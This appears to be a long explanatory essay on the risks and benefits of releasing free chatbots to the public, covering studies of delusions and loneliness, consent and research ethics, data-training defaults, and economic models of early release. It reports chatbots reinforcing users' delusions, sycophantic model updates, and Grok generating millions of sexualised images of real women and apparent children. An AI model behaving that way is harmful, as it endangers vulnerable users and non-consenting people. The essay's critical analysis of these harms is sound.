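*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar search at a large American medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients. In 61% of those cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. Someone in a first episode has not been diagnosed before, so they and their family may not recognise what is happening.

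Even a detailed case can leave the cause uncertain. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She was also sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Any of these could have contributed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of such reports, concludes that they suggest ways a chatbot could worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

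There is much stronger evidence that chatbots reinforce existing delusions than that they create new ones. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis of delusional users' conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced their delusions. Reinforcing a delusion is a failure even if the illness began before the chat.

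### What controlled trials have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials of chatbot use and wellbeing. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

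Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well talk more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT played a part.

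Differences between the assigned groups are stronger evidence of cause. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open conversation, but less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned voice were a little less lonely and a little less dependent than those assigned text, but these differences were smaller among heavy users.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford then varied the chatbot's personality. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.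 Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

The warm models had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, but they did make people more attached. Sadness at the end of a conversation was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm models than with the cold ones. People at first found the warm models 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points over the month. For 23% of participants, the desire to keep talking to the AI grew even as they liked it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence.

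The researchers expressed this risk as a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. That number was 11 for emotional conversations with a warm model, compared with political conversations with a cold one. The pattern is an early sign, not a diagnosis. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

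The best evidence on the effects of giving up chatbots comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

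Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People also met others in person more often and felt more supported, and some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change measurably. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

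This result calls for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. The trial also excluded the people who valued AI most, since everyone who took part had been willing to give it up for $40 a week. If the effect is real, it also differs in kind from the harms in the court cases. A search for bad replies would miss it, because ChatGPT can leave people with fewer reasons to talk to each other by answering their questions well.

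Companion chatbots, designed for friendship, have a mixed record. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI predicted lower wellbeing about a year later. However, the study did not randomise participants, and only 439 of the 1,182 answered the second survey. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

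Together, the trials suggest that the average effects are small, whether helpful or harmful. But the trials are far too small to detect rare, serious harms. If 0.07% of people develop signs of psychosis or mania, a trial of 625 people would probably include none of them.

### People who never signed up

Users can stop using a chatbot that harms them, but people whom a user targets with it cannot opt out, and they gain nothing from the free service.

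The clearest example involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, often beneath the original. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

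On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Free users could still edit photographs through Grok's separate app and website. Five days later, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers, but reporters still found ways to get such pictures from the app.

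Charging for a feature limits abuse somewhat, because far fewer people can use it and a payment card makes them easier to identify. But a woman in a fabricated picture is harmed just as much if its maker has a subscription. Limiting the feature to subscribers changed who could request such pictures, but the fault was that Grok would make them at all.

xAI also did not need the public to discover that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. Journalists had reported this in May 2025, and any tester could have checked it in a minute. The release therefore exposed people to a danger that the company should already have known about. Having more free users increased the number of people harmed, but added almost nothing to what xAI could learn.

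### What people gain from free access

Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with a crisis. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million conversations, in which practical guidance made up 28.8%, looking for information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages.

People do not pay for most of this help, so sales figures do not measure its value. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) by asking American users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion for 2024 when multiplied by 82 million adult users and twelve months.

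The average includes paying customers and enthusiasts, and a typical free user probably values the service less. But even a tenth of the average would be $118 a year, more than twenty times the $5.20 it might cost to serve a free user under the earlier assumptions. Participants in the abstinence trial accepted $40 a week, or about $173 a month. That is consistent with an average of $98 a month, but it only sets an upper limit on how much those participants valued the service, and they were selected because they accepted the payment.

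These sums measure what people want, which can differ from what is good for them. Participants in the abstinence trial required payment to give up something that seems to have made them slightly lonelier, and many people in the British trial wanted more of a chatbot they were enjoying less. The estimate also leaves out harm to other people, such as the women in Grok's pictures. Only very large hidden harms would cancel benefits of this size, but those harms fall heavily on a few people while the benefits are spread across many.

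Free access matters most to people with few alternatives. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. In Nigeria, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's free Copilot assistant with a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that pupils offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in the final test than those who were not. Some of that gain must have come from the extra lessons and the teachers, but a school with little money could not have run the programme if it had needed to buy each pupil a subscription.

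Some people in distress also find chatbots helpful. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Without a comparison group, we can't confirm what would have happened to those 30 otherwise. The same is true of cases of harm, and it would be inconsistent to believe users' accounts only when they blame the chatbot.

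Trials provide stronger evidence for apps designed to support mental health. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that, over a semester, students offered a wellbeing app called Flourish had modest gains in positive mood and became less lonely compared with students who were not offered it. These results are better evidence of what AI can do than of how free ChatGPT affects its users, because researchers closely supervised Therabot's conversations and nobody does this for the billion people using a general chatbot.

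Chatbots may matter less as a last resort than either side assumes. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 students in England, 2.7% of whom used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those users were also getting help elsewhere, though about two-thirds still wanted more. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that in America as many as 13% of people aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, used AI for mental health advice. The article adds that psychosis most often begins at about that age, so the people most likely to turn to a chatbot include many of those it could harm most.

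### Do free users get weaker protection?

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study led from Columbia University and published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026, compared free and paid versions of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them. In August 2025 they sent each message once to the free version, GPT-5 on a paid plan and the older GPT-4o. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated the replies.

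All three versions did badly. With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for a psychotic message as for an ordinary one, compared with about 8.5 times as high with paid GPT-5. The gap between the two versions was therefore about threefold, but news reports have made the first figure sound like a comparison between free and paying users, as in Dolan's (2026) headline, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*.

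Odds also exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. If 5% of ordinary messages received a poor reply from each version, the study's ratios would imply poor replies to about 58% of psychotic messages on the free version and 31% on the paid one. That would still be a serious difference, but the estimates are imprecise, and the versions' confidence intervals overlapped, according to JAMA Network.

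The study has other limits. The researchers tested free access by using ChatGPT without an account, but many free users log in and may get a different model. They tested single messages, although the worst reported cases involved very long conversations. OpenAI revised GPT-5 two months later, and Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that the study could not assess newer versions.

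Free users may also be more vulnerable. People at risk of psychosis are more likely than others to be poor, as the Columbia researchers note, and teenagers seldom have money for a subscription. Free users often get smaller models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved less on factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

But paying can also bring dangers. Higher limits allow longer conversations, in which safeguards are weaker, and people who feel attached to a chatbot have a reason to subscribe. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model. After many users protested, the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers only. Adam Raine took out a paid account in January 2025, according to The New York Times.

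No published figures settle whether free users are harmed more often than paying ones. The clinical records and lawsuits seldom specify whether the person had a free or paid ChatGPT plan, and OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis cover ChatGPT as a whole. The company could divide those estimates by plan, as it did when it reported how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was for free and paying users.

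## Have users agreed to be testers?

Everyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms of service, but whether they have agreed to be testers depends on what they knew at the time and what they could have refused. A company that learns from the public exposes people to a model's faults and also uses their conversations, and a person might accept one without the other. Someone who opts out of training still gets a model with the same faults as everyone else.

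### What informed consent would require

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, compared three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments; the Helsinki Declaration, which guides doctors; and the Common Rule, which governs most research funded by the US government. All three require informed consent. Researchers must give people the information they need to decide, and participants must understand it, take part voluntarily and be free to leave.

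Free chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, and OpenAI published a list of known faults when it launched ChatGPT. A consent form like those used in medical trials would be more specific. It would list foreseeable harms, such as worsening delusions or emotional dependence, and disclose any A/B test.

Some of the information users would need to give informed consent doesn't exist yet. Van de Poel points out that doctors running a trial usually know at least what kinds of harm to expect, while the risks of a new technology may be entirely unknown. Public use is supposed to reveal failures that the developer did not foresee, and a consent form cannot describe those.

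Most users probably understand little of what they accept. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had to read six OpenAI documents to learn how the company used people's chats. They found such work challenging even as researchers, and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. A chatbot is unusually well suited to explaining its own risks and checking that the user understands them, but signing up takes only a click.

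Of the conditions for valid consent, chatbot use best meets the requirement that consent be voluntary. People generally choose to use ChatGPT, mostly because it helps them. The choice is less free for a pupil whose teacher has built a lesson around a chatbot. Having no good alternative does not by itself invalidate consent, since patients can validly agree to the only treatment available. Someone who uses a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist may therefore still consent validly, even if the choice seems less free.

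Users can stop using a chatbot whenever they like, but their ability to withdraw from testing is limited. They cannot withdraw from an A/B test they don't know about. If a company has already trained a model on their conversations, deleting the chats does not remove their influence from the model. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot may also find it hard to stop.

People who sign up for a chatbot do so voluntarily, but they are poorly informed by the standards of medical research. The same is true of most consumer products, and few people would want to sign a consent form before trying a new search engine. Medical research standards matter here only if releasing a chatbot resembles research closely enough for similar duties to apply.

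### Why the research rules do not apply

American law mostly doesn't require private companies to submit their research on people to *institutional review boards*, the committees that examine a study's risks and consent procedures before it starts. The legal basis for these boards is the Common Rule, which many universities apply to all their research on people. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explains that the rule doesn't cover a private company that spends its own money. Makers of drugs and medical devices are the main exception.

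President Clinton and a federal committee on radiation experiments both argued for extending the Common Rule to private research. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), the prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce.

The need for a review can therefore depend on who funds the work. A psychologist with a federal grant would normally need a review board's approval to give 100 people an unusually flattering chatbot, but a company can give the same chatbot to millions without it. Williams and Carroll's group tested manipulative models only on simulated users, partly because of ethical doubts like these.

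In 2014, Facebook published a study of *emotional contagion*, the spread of moods from one person to another. The company had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without their knowledge, according to *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*. Users who were shown fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, while users who were shown fewer negative posts did the opposite.

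According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people objected to the study because users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The journal that published the study soon added an expression of concern. Facebook's terms did allow research on user data, but Social Science Space reported some doubt about whether those clauses were in force at the time. Facebook's academic partners had received only anonymised data, which exempted them from review.

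Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) called for informed consent and real oversight in corporate research. An update to the post noted that Cornell University, whose researchers had worked on the study, now committed to applying the Common Rule only to federally funded work. A privately funded study therefore does not automatically fall under the rule when a university takes part.

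*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* argues that Facebook manipulated and harmed the participants in its experiment, but also cites scholars who found the experiment acceptable and wanted more like it.

### Mass release as an experiment

Facebook designed its study as an experiment, but Van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology can be an experiment even if nobody designs it that way. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. Each new frontier model is at least partly experimental in this sense, because its developer cannot be sure that experience with earlier models still applies.

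Since some effects appear only in use, van de Poel wants society to introduce new technologies gradually, watch what happens and correct mistakes, rather than have companies keep them off the market. OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment, but van de Poel adds sixteen conditions, derived from medical research ethics, that such an experiment should meet. The table applies nine of them to free chatbots, using cases from earlier sections.

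| Van de Poel's condition | How free chatbots compare |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | True of failures too rare or strange for tests, but any tester could have found that Grok would undress women in photographs |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Companies monitor use, but their staff or contractors may read private chats |
| Ability and willingness to stop | OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days |
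| Deliberate, gradual growth | OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, but offered Dots to its highest-paying subscribers first |
| Reasonable hope of social benefit | Strong evidence of benefit |
| Informed subjects | General warnings, and often no notice of A/B tests |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | None for the launch of ChatGPT |
| Influence of subjects over the experiment | Users can rate replies but have no collective say |
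| Extra protection for vulnerable people | Safeguards exist for teenagers and people in crisis, but have failed |

Companies do fairly well at monitoring and at stopping a bad update, which any well-run online service needs to do anyway. They do worst on the conditions that would give users or public authorities some power over a release. Critics who call mass release an unsupervised experiment are right in the sense that, for most of ChatGPT's history, no outsider could have stopped it, though the developer supervises it closely.

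Van de Poel's definition of an experiment would also cover the first smartphones and social networks, and few people think a legislature should have approved each of them. Calling a chatbot's release an experiment is therefore a weaker argument for requiring approval than critics sometimes suggest. His conditions matter more when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. Outside review is easier to justify for a chatbot that talks every week with more than a million people showing signs of suicidal intent than for a new photo filter.

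### Why object to the test and accept the launch?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the best reply to the complaint about experiments. It found that people often accept giving everyone either of two untested policies, yet object to a trial that would show which is better.

In one of their 16 studies, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. One group read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, another that the director would put up a poster in every treatment room, and a third that the director would compare the two methods by assigning patients at random. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment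 2.74 on average.

None of the descriptions mentioned asking patients for consent. In the four experiments whose written comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made this complaint, although its patients had no more say. About a quarter of people judging a trial objected to experimentation itself, with phrases like "playing with lives", compared with only one of the 791 people judging a policy. Doctors and other healthcare workers were just as averse to the trials.

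Meyer and colleagues conclude that the world outside an experiment is often "the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". Pearson Education, for example, drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software. Students who received no encouragement attempted more problems. If the company had assumed the messages would help and shown them to everyone, it would probably have drawn no criticism and made its software worse.

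OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 illustrates this argument well. The company A/B tested it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. A critic who objects only to the A/B test is objecting to the step that put far fewer people at risk.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute how much people dislike experiments. In *Experimentation Aversion*, they compare the problem to serving guests one of two desserts at random. If 30% cannot eat dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is bad for 30%, but a random choice between them will worry 60%, even though those guests have nothing against experiments. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios to allow for this, the experiments scored 3.48 on average, about the same as each person's less favoured policy (3.44).

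In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same 1,955 people to judge two policies and a trial comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the trial below even the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the trial but to neither policy. The fifth scenario, about self-driving cars, was the exception and is also the closest to AI. Opinion was also split, with 44% ranking the trial worst and 37% ranking it best.

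The argument continued in 2023, when Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli published *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, a reply to a team that had reproduced the original result but not found it in six altered versions. Some people clearly have an aversion to experiments, but its strength depends on the case and how researchers describe it.

Even a strong aversion to experiments would answer only part of the case against mass release. Meyer and colleagues chose policies that people found acceptable and that nobody knew to be inferior. A company that releases a model despite its own testers' doubts is in a different position. Dietvorst and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook, arguing that people disliked what the company did to its users and would have disliked it even without an experiment.

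The inconsistency also doesn't show which reaction people should change. If a trial and a universal launch equally lack consent, one could accept both or object to both. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

Most importantly, Meyer and colleagues defend controlled trials, and a mass release is usually not one. When a company gives a new model to everyone, no group keeps the old model for comparison, and the company may measure little beyond clicks and complaints. This is like the hospital in their study putting up posters in every room without finding out whether they work. Anyone persuaded by their argument should want companies to run more small trials before launch and to measure harm in them.

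### Consent to the use of conversations

Companies ask more explicitly for permission to use people's data than to expose them to risk, but they usually assume consent unless users opt out. King and colleagues examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, training on chats only if users opted in, until it switched to an opt-out policy in September 2025. The table shows four of the six companies at that time. Companies revise these policies often.

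| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Lets users opt out | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the route was unclear | No clear route |
| How long it keeps chats | Some or all indefinitely | Five years, or 30 days after opting out | 18 months by default, or three years if a person has reviewed them | No fixed limit |
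| Mentions human review for training | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Allowed, and probably included in training | Not allowed | Allowed, but included only if they opt in | Allowed, and probably included in training |

Defaults matter because most people never change them. OpenAI labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing. User data does help developers correct faults, but the label mentions only that benefit. A user deciding whether to change the setting would also want to know how long OpenAI keeps the chats and who may read them.

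Anthropic's earlier policy shows that a company can build frontier models without training on consumers' chats by default. Its change of policy suggests that it found the additional data valuable or that few users had opted in. A company that asks people to opt in learns how many agree, which it cannot learn from a setting that most have never opened.

OpenAI and Google also offered temporary chats, which they did not use for training. OpenAI deleted these chats after 30 days and Google after three. People could therefore keep a conversation about their health out of training while sharing one about a recipe. But they had to think about privacy before they started typing, and people often reveal sensitive things halfway through a conversation.

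Privacy and safety conflict most sharply over human review, because sometimes only a person reading a conversation will recognise a failure in it. OpenAI and Google both warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, but that advice is hard to follow for someone asking about a rash or a divorce. King and colleagues cite a press report in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users.

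In a proposed class action in 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's policies did mention human review in May 2025, so the case may depend on whether a sentence in a policy counts as consent.

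### A free chatbot that asked first

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, Cornell University and other institutions showed that a free chatbot can ask for permission more openly. From April 2023 to May 2024 they paid for public access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for users' conversations. According to *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), visitors first saw an agreement explaining what the researchers would collect, how they might use it and that they might publish it. Visitors had to accept this agreement, then confirm in a separate window that they agreed to the publication or sharing of their data, before they could start chatting. They did not need an account.

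The project collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. Before publishing them, the researchers removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and replaced each IP address with a code.

Zhao and colleagues found seven widely used jailbreaks in the data, the most effective of which worked 71% of the time. They also saw toxic replies fall sharply after June 2023, which they attributed mainly to an update by OpenAI. A large group of people who had knowingly agreed to share their chats could therefore help show both where a model was weak and whether a fix had worked.

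These users were not representative of the public. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5% of their messages as toxic, and most of those were sexual. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that the way WildChat collected data may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the service may also have attracted people with low incomes or from countries where ChatGPT was banned. A developer that relied only on such volunteers would learn more about jailbreaks than about how a model treats ordinary users, such as worried parents.

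Asking users twice for consent did not guarantee that they understood what they were agreeing to. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that some users typed in personal and sensitive information even after agreeing to its publication. Users who change their minds cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later release of 4.8 million conversations, used the coded addresses to link chats that probably came from the same person. The original researchers had warned that this was possible, but a user clicking through two screens may not have thought of it.

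WildChat is also small next to a commercial chatbot. A service with a billion conversations a day would match WildChat's million conversations in about a minute and a half. If a failure never appeared in WildChat, we could conclude only, by the rule of three, that it probably occurs in fewer than three in a million similar conversations. That is useful evidence, but it is little help in assessing the rarest dangers. A company with ChatGPT's audience could collect far more conversations from volunteers, since even 1% of its free users would be 11 million people.

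Even WildChat asked only for consent to the use of data. The terms that Zhao and colleagues list cover its collection, use, sharing and storage, but do not mention the risk that the model might give harmful advice.

### People who cannot agree by clicking

Children can click to agree, but King and colleagues point out that they cannot legally consent to the use of their data for training. They found that four of the six developers appeared to include children's chats. Microsoft said it did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, but it did not require people to verify their age before opening an account, so its rule depended partly on children telling the truth. Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 in May 2025.

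To check ages more strictly, a company may have to collect identity documents or facial images from adults as well. Excluding teenagers would also deny them a useful tutor. An experiment can meet van de Poel's condition for vulnerable people by leaving them out, giving them extra protection or making sure that they particularly benefit. Google said it let teenagers use a chatbot but kept their conversations out of training unless they opted in. That gives them some extra protection, but only for their data, and the gravest harms to minors have come from chatbots' replies.

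*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes several lawsuits over children's data. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's alleged acquisition of such data. The next day, eight state attorneys general sued the company separately. They mainly claim that OpenAI misrepresented its products as safe, but they also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to identify which users were children.

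The difficulty is greater for people who never use the product. A user may describe a sister's illness or upload a friend's photograph, and neither the sister nor the friend has a setting for opting out. King and colleagues add that models can learn personal details about non-users from web pages and infer other details. The women in Grok's fabricated pictures had not accepted the product's terms of service, and neither had Suzanne Adams, whose son had delusions about her that ChatGPT reinforced.

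Residents of Phoenix, Arizona, made the same complaint about Waymo's self-driving cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test" (quoted in Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*). Unlike passengers, pedestrians do not choose to encounter the cars.

Van de Poel observes that it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, and that requiring each person's consent would let one person veto something that benefits millions. He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he also requires a fair distribution of risks and compensation for irreversible harm. Dobbe and colleagues mention that a handful of American cities have banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Those cities decided collectively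 for residents who could not all have been asked individually.

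## Does society learn more safely by releasing early or by testing first?

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. A pause helps most if people can learn about the dangers while they wait, and economists who have modelled the choice disagree about whether they can. Some assume that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, while others assume that they can discover them with time and study.

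### Why a release can pay despite an expected loss

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who wants the best result for society and decides how widely people adopt an AI technology in each of two periods. If everyone adopts it, society gains a benefit *b* in that period. With probability *μ*, the technology is harmful and also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If a share *x* of people adopt it, both amounts are multiplied by *x*. A gain in the second period counts for *δ* times as much as the same gain in the first.

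The planner can discover damage only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals *x*, the share of people who adopted it. A release to everyone settles the matter, while a release to 10% reveals existing harm one time in ten. If no harm appears, the planner grows more confident, and the probability of damage falls from *μ* to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

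Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 and the probability of damage, *μ*, is 0.3. A planner who could learn nothing would expect to lose 0.2 in each period, since *b* − *μd* = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and would keep the technology off the market. Without learning, release is worthwhile only if *μ* is below *b*/*d*, which is 0.25.

Learning changes the answer, provided the planner can withdraw the technology. Full release still loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the planner finds the technology safe and earns 1 in the second period, and a 30% chance that the planner finds it harmful, withdraws it and earns nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the whole plan 0.43. In general, full release beats no release if

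*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0, which means *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

With these numbers, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. When *μ* is between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner accepts an expected loss now to gain information that will improve the next decision.

A small initial release is a poor choice in this model. If 10% of people adopt the technology and no harm appears, the probability of damage falls only to 0.28. That is still too high to justify a wider release, so the planner loses 0.02 with no benefit. Releasing to half the population is worth 0.125, much less than releasing to everyone. These results depend on the assumption that a trial on 10% of people has only a 10% chance of revealing harm.

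### When people cannot go back

Gans also considers a technology that people cannot give up once they have adopted it. Discovering the damage then helps only those who have not yet adopted. If the planner releases the technology to a share *x* at first, and to everyone later if no harm appears, the expected payoff is

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first of the two products is what the plan would yield without any learning, and the second is the value of learning. Damage exists and comes to light with probability *μx*, and the discovery spares each person in the remaining 1 − *x* of the population a net loss of *d* − *b*. Learning has no value if nobody adopts, because there is nothing to observe, or if everybody adopts, because nobody is left to spare.

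The payoff is highest at

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / [2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)],

unless this exceeds 1, in which case full release is best. That happens when *μ* is below *b* / [*d* + *δ*(*d* − *b*)], or about 0.15. Once *μ* passes 0.25, the planner can also refuse to release the technology at all and earn zero. Writing *B* for *δμ*(*d* − *b*), the best partial release earns *δ*(*b* − *μd*) + (*b* − *μd* + *B*)² / 4*B*, which falls to zero when *μ* is about 0.29. Just below that point the best plan is still to release to 41% of people, and just above it the best plan is to release to nobody.

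| Probability of damage (*μ*) | Best first release without learning | With learning, if people can go back | With learning, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 0.20 | Everyone | Everyone | 69% |
| 0.28 | No one | Everyone | 42% |
| 0.35 | No one | Everyone | No one |
| 0.45 | No one | No one | No one |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more careful, but a moderately pessimistic one should still release the technology to some people to learn.

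Three formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from the payoffs it sets out. They give the limit for a reversible release as 0.61 instead of the correct 0.39, and the point at which an irreversible release stops being worthwhile as 0.33 instead of 0.29. At *μ* = 0.20, they give the share of people who should receive an irreversible release as 94% instead of 69%. Correcting the three errors weakens the case for early release but does not reverse it. According to its abstract, the version that Gans (2025) published under the same title in *Economic Policy* still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse it.

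### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. (Acemoglu had signed the letter asking for a pause.) In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

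In the paper's model, news of a disaster arrives at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just by waiting. In its numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without one lowers the odds by about 5%, so the probability falls to 8.4% after 20 disaster-free years and 3.3% after 40.

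The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to add others faster as confidence grows. All sectors should have adopted the new technology after about 40 years if it raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

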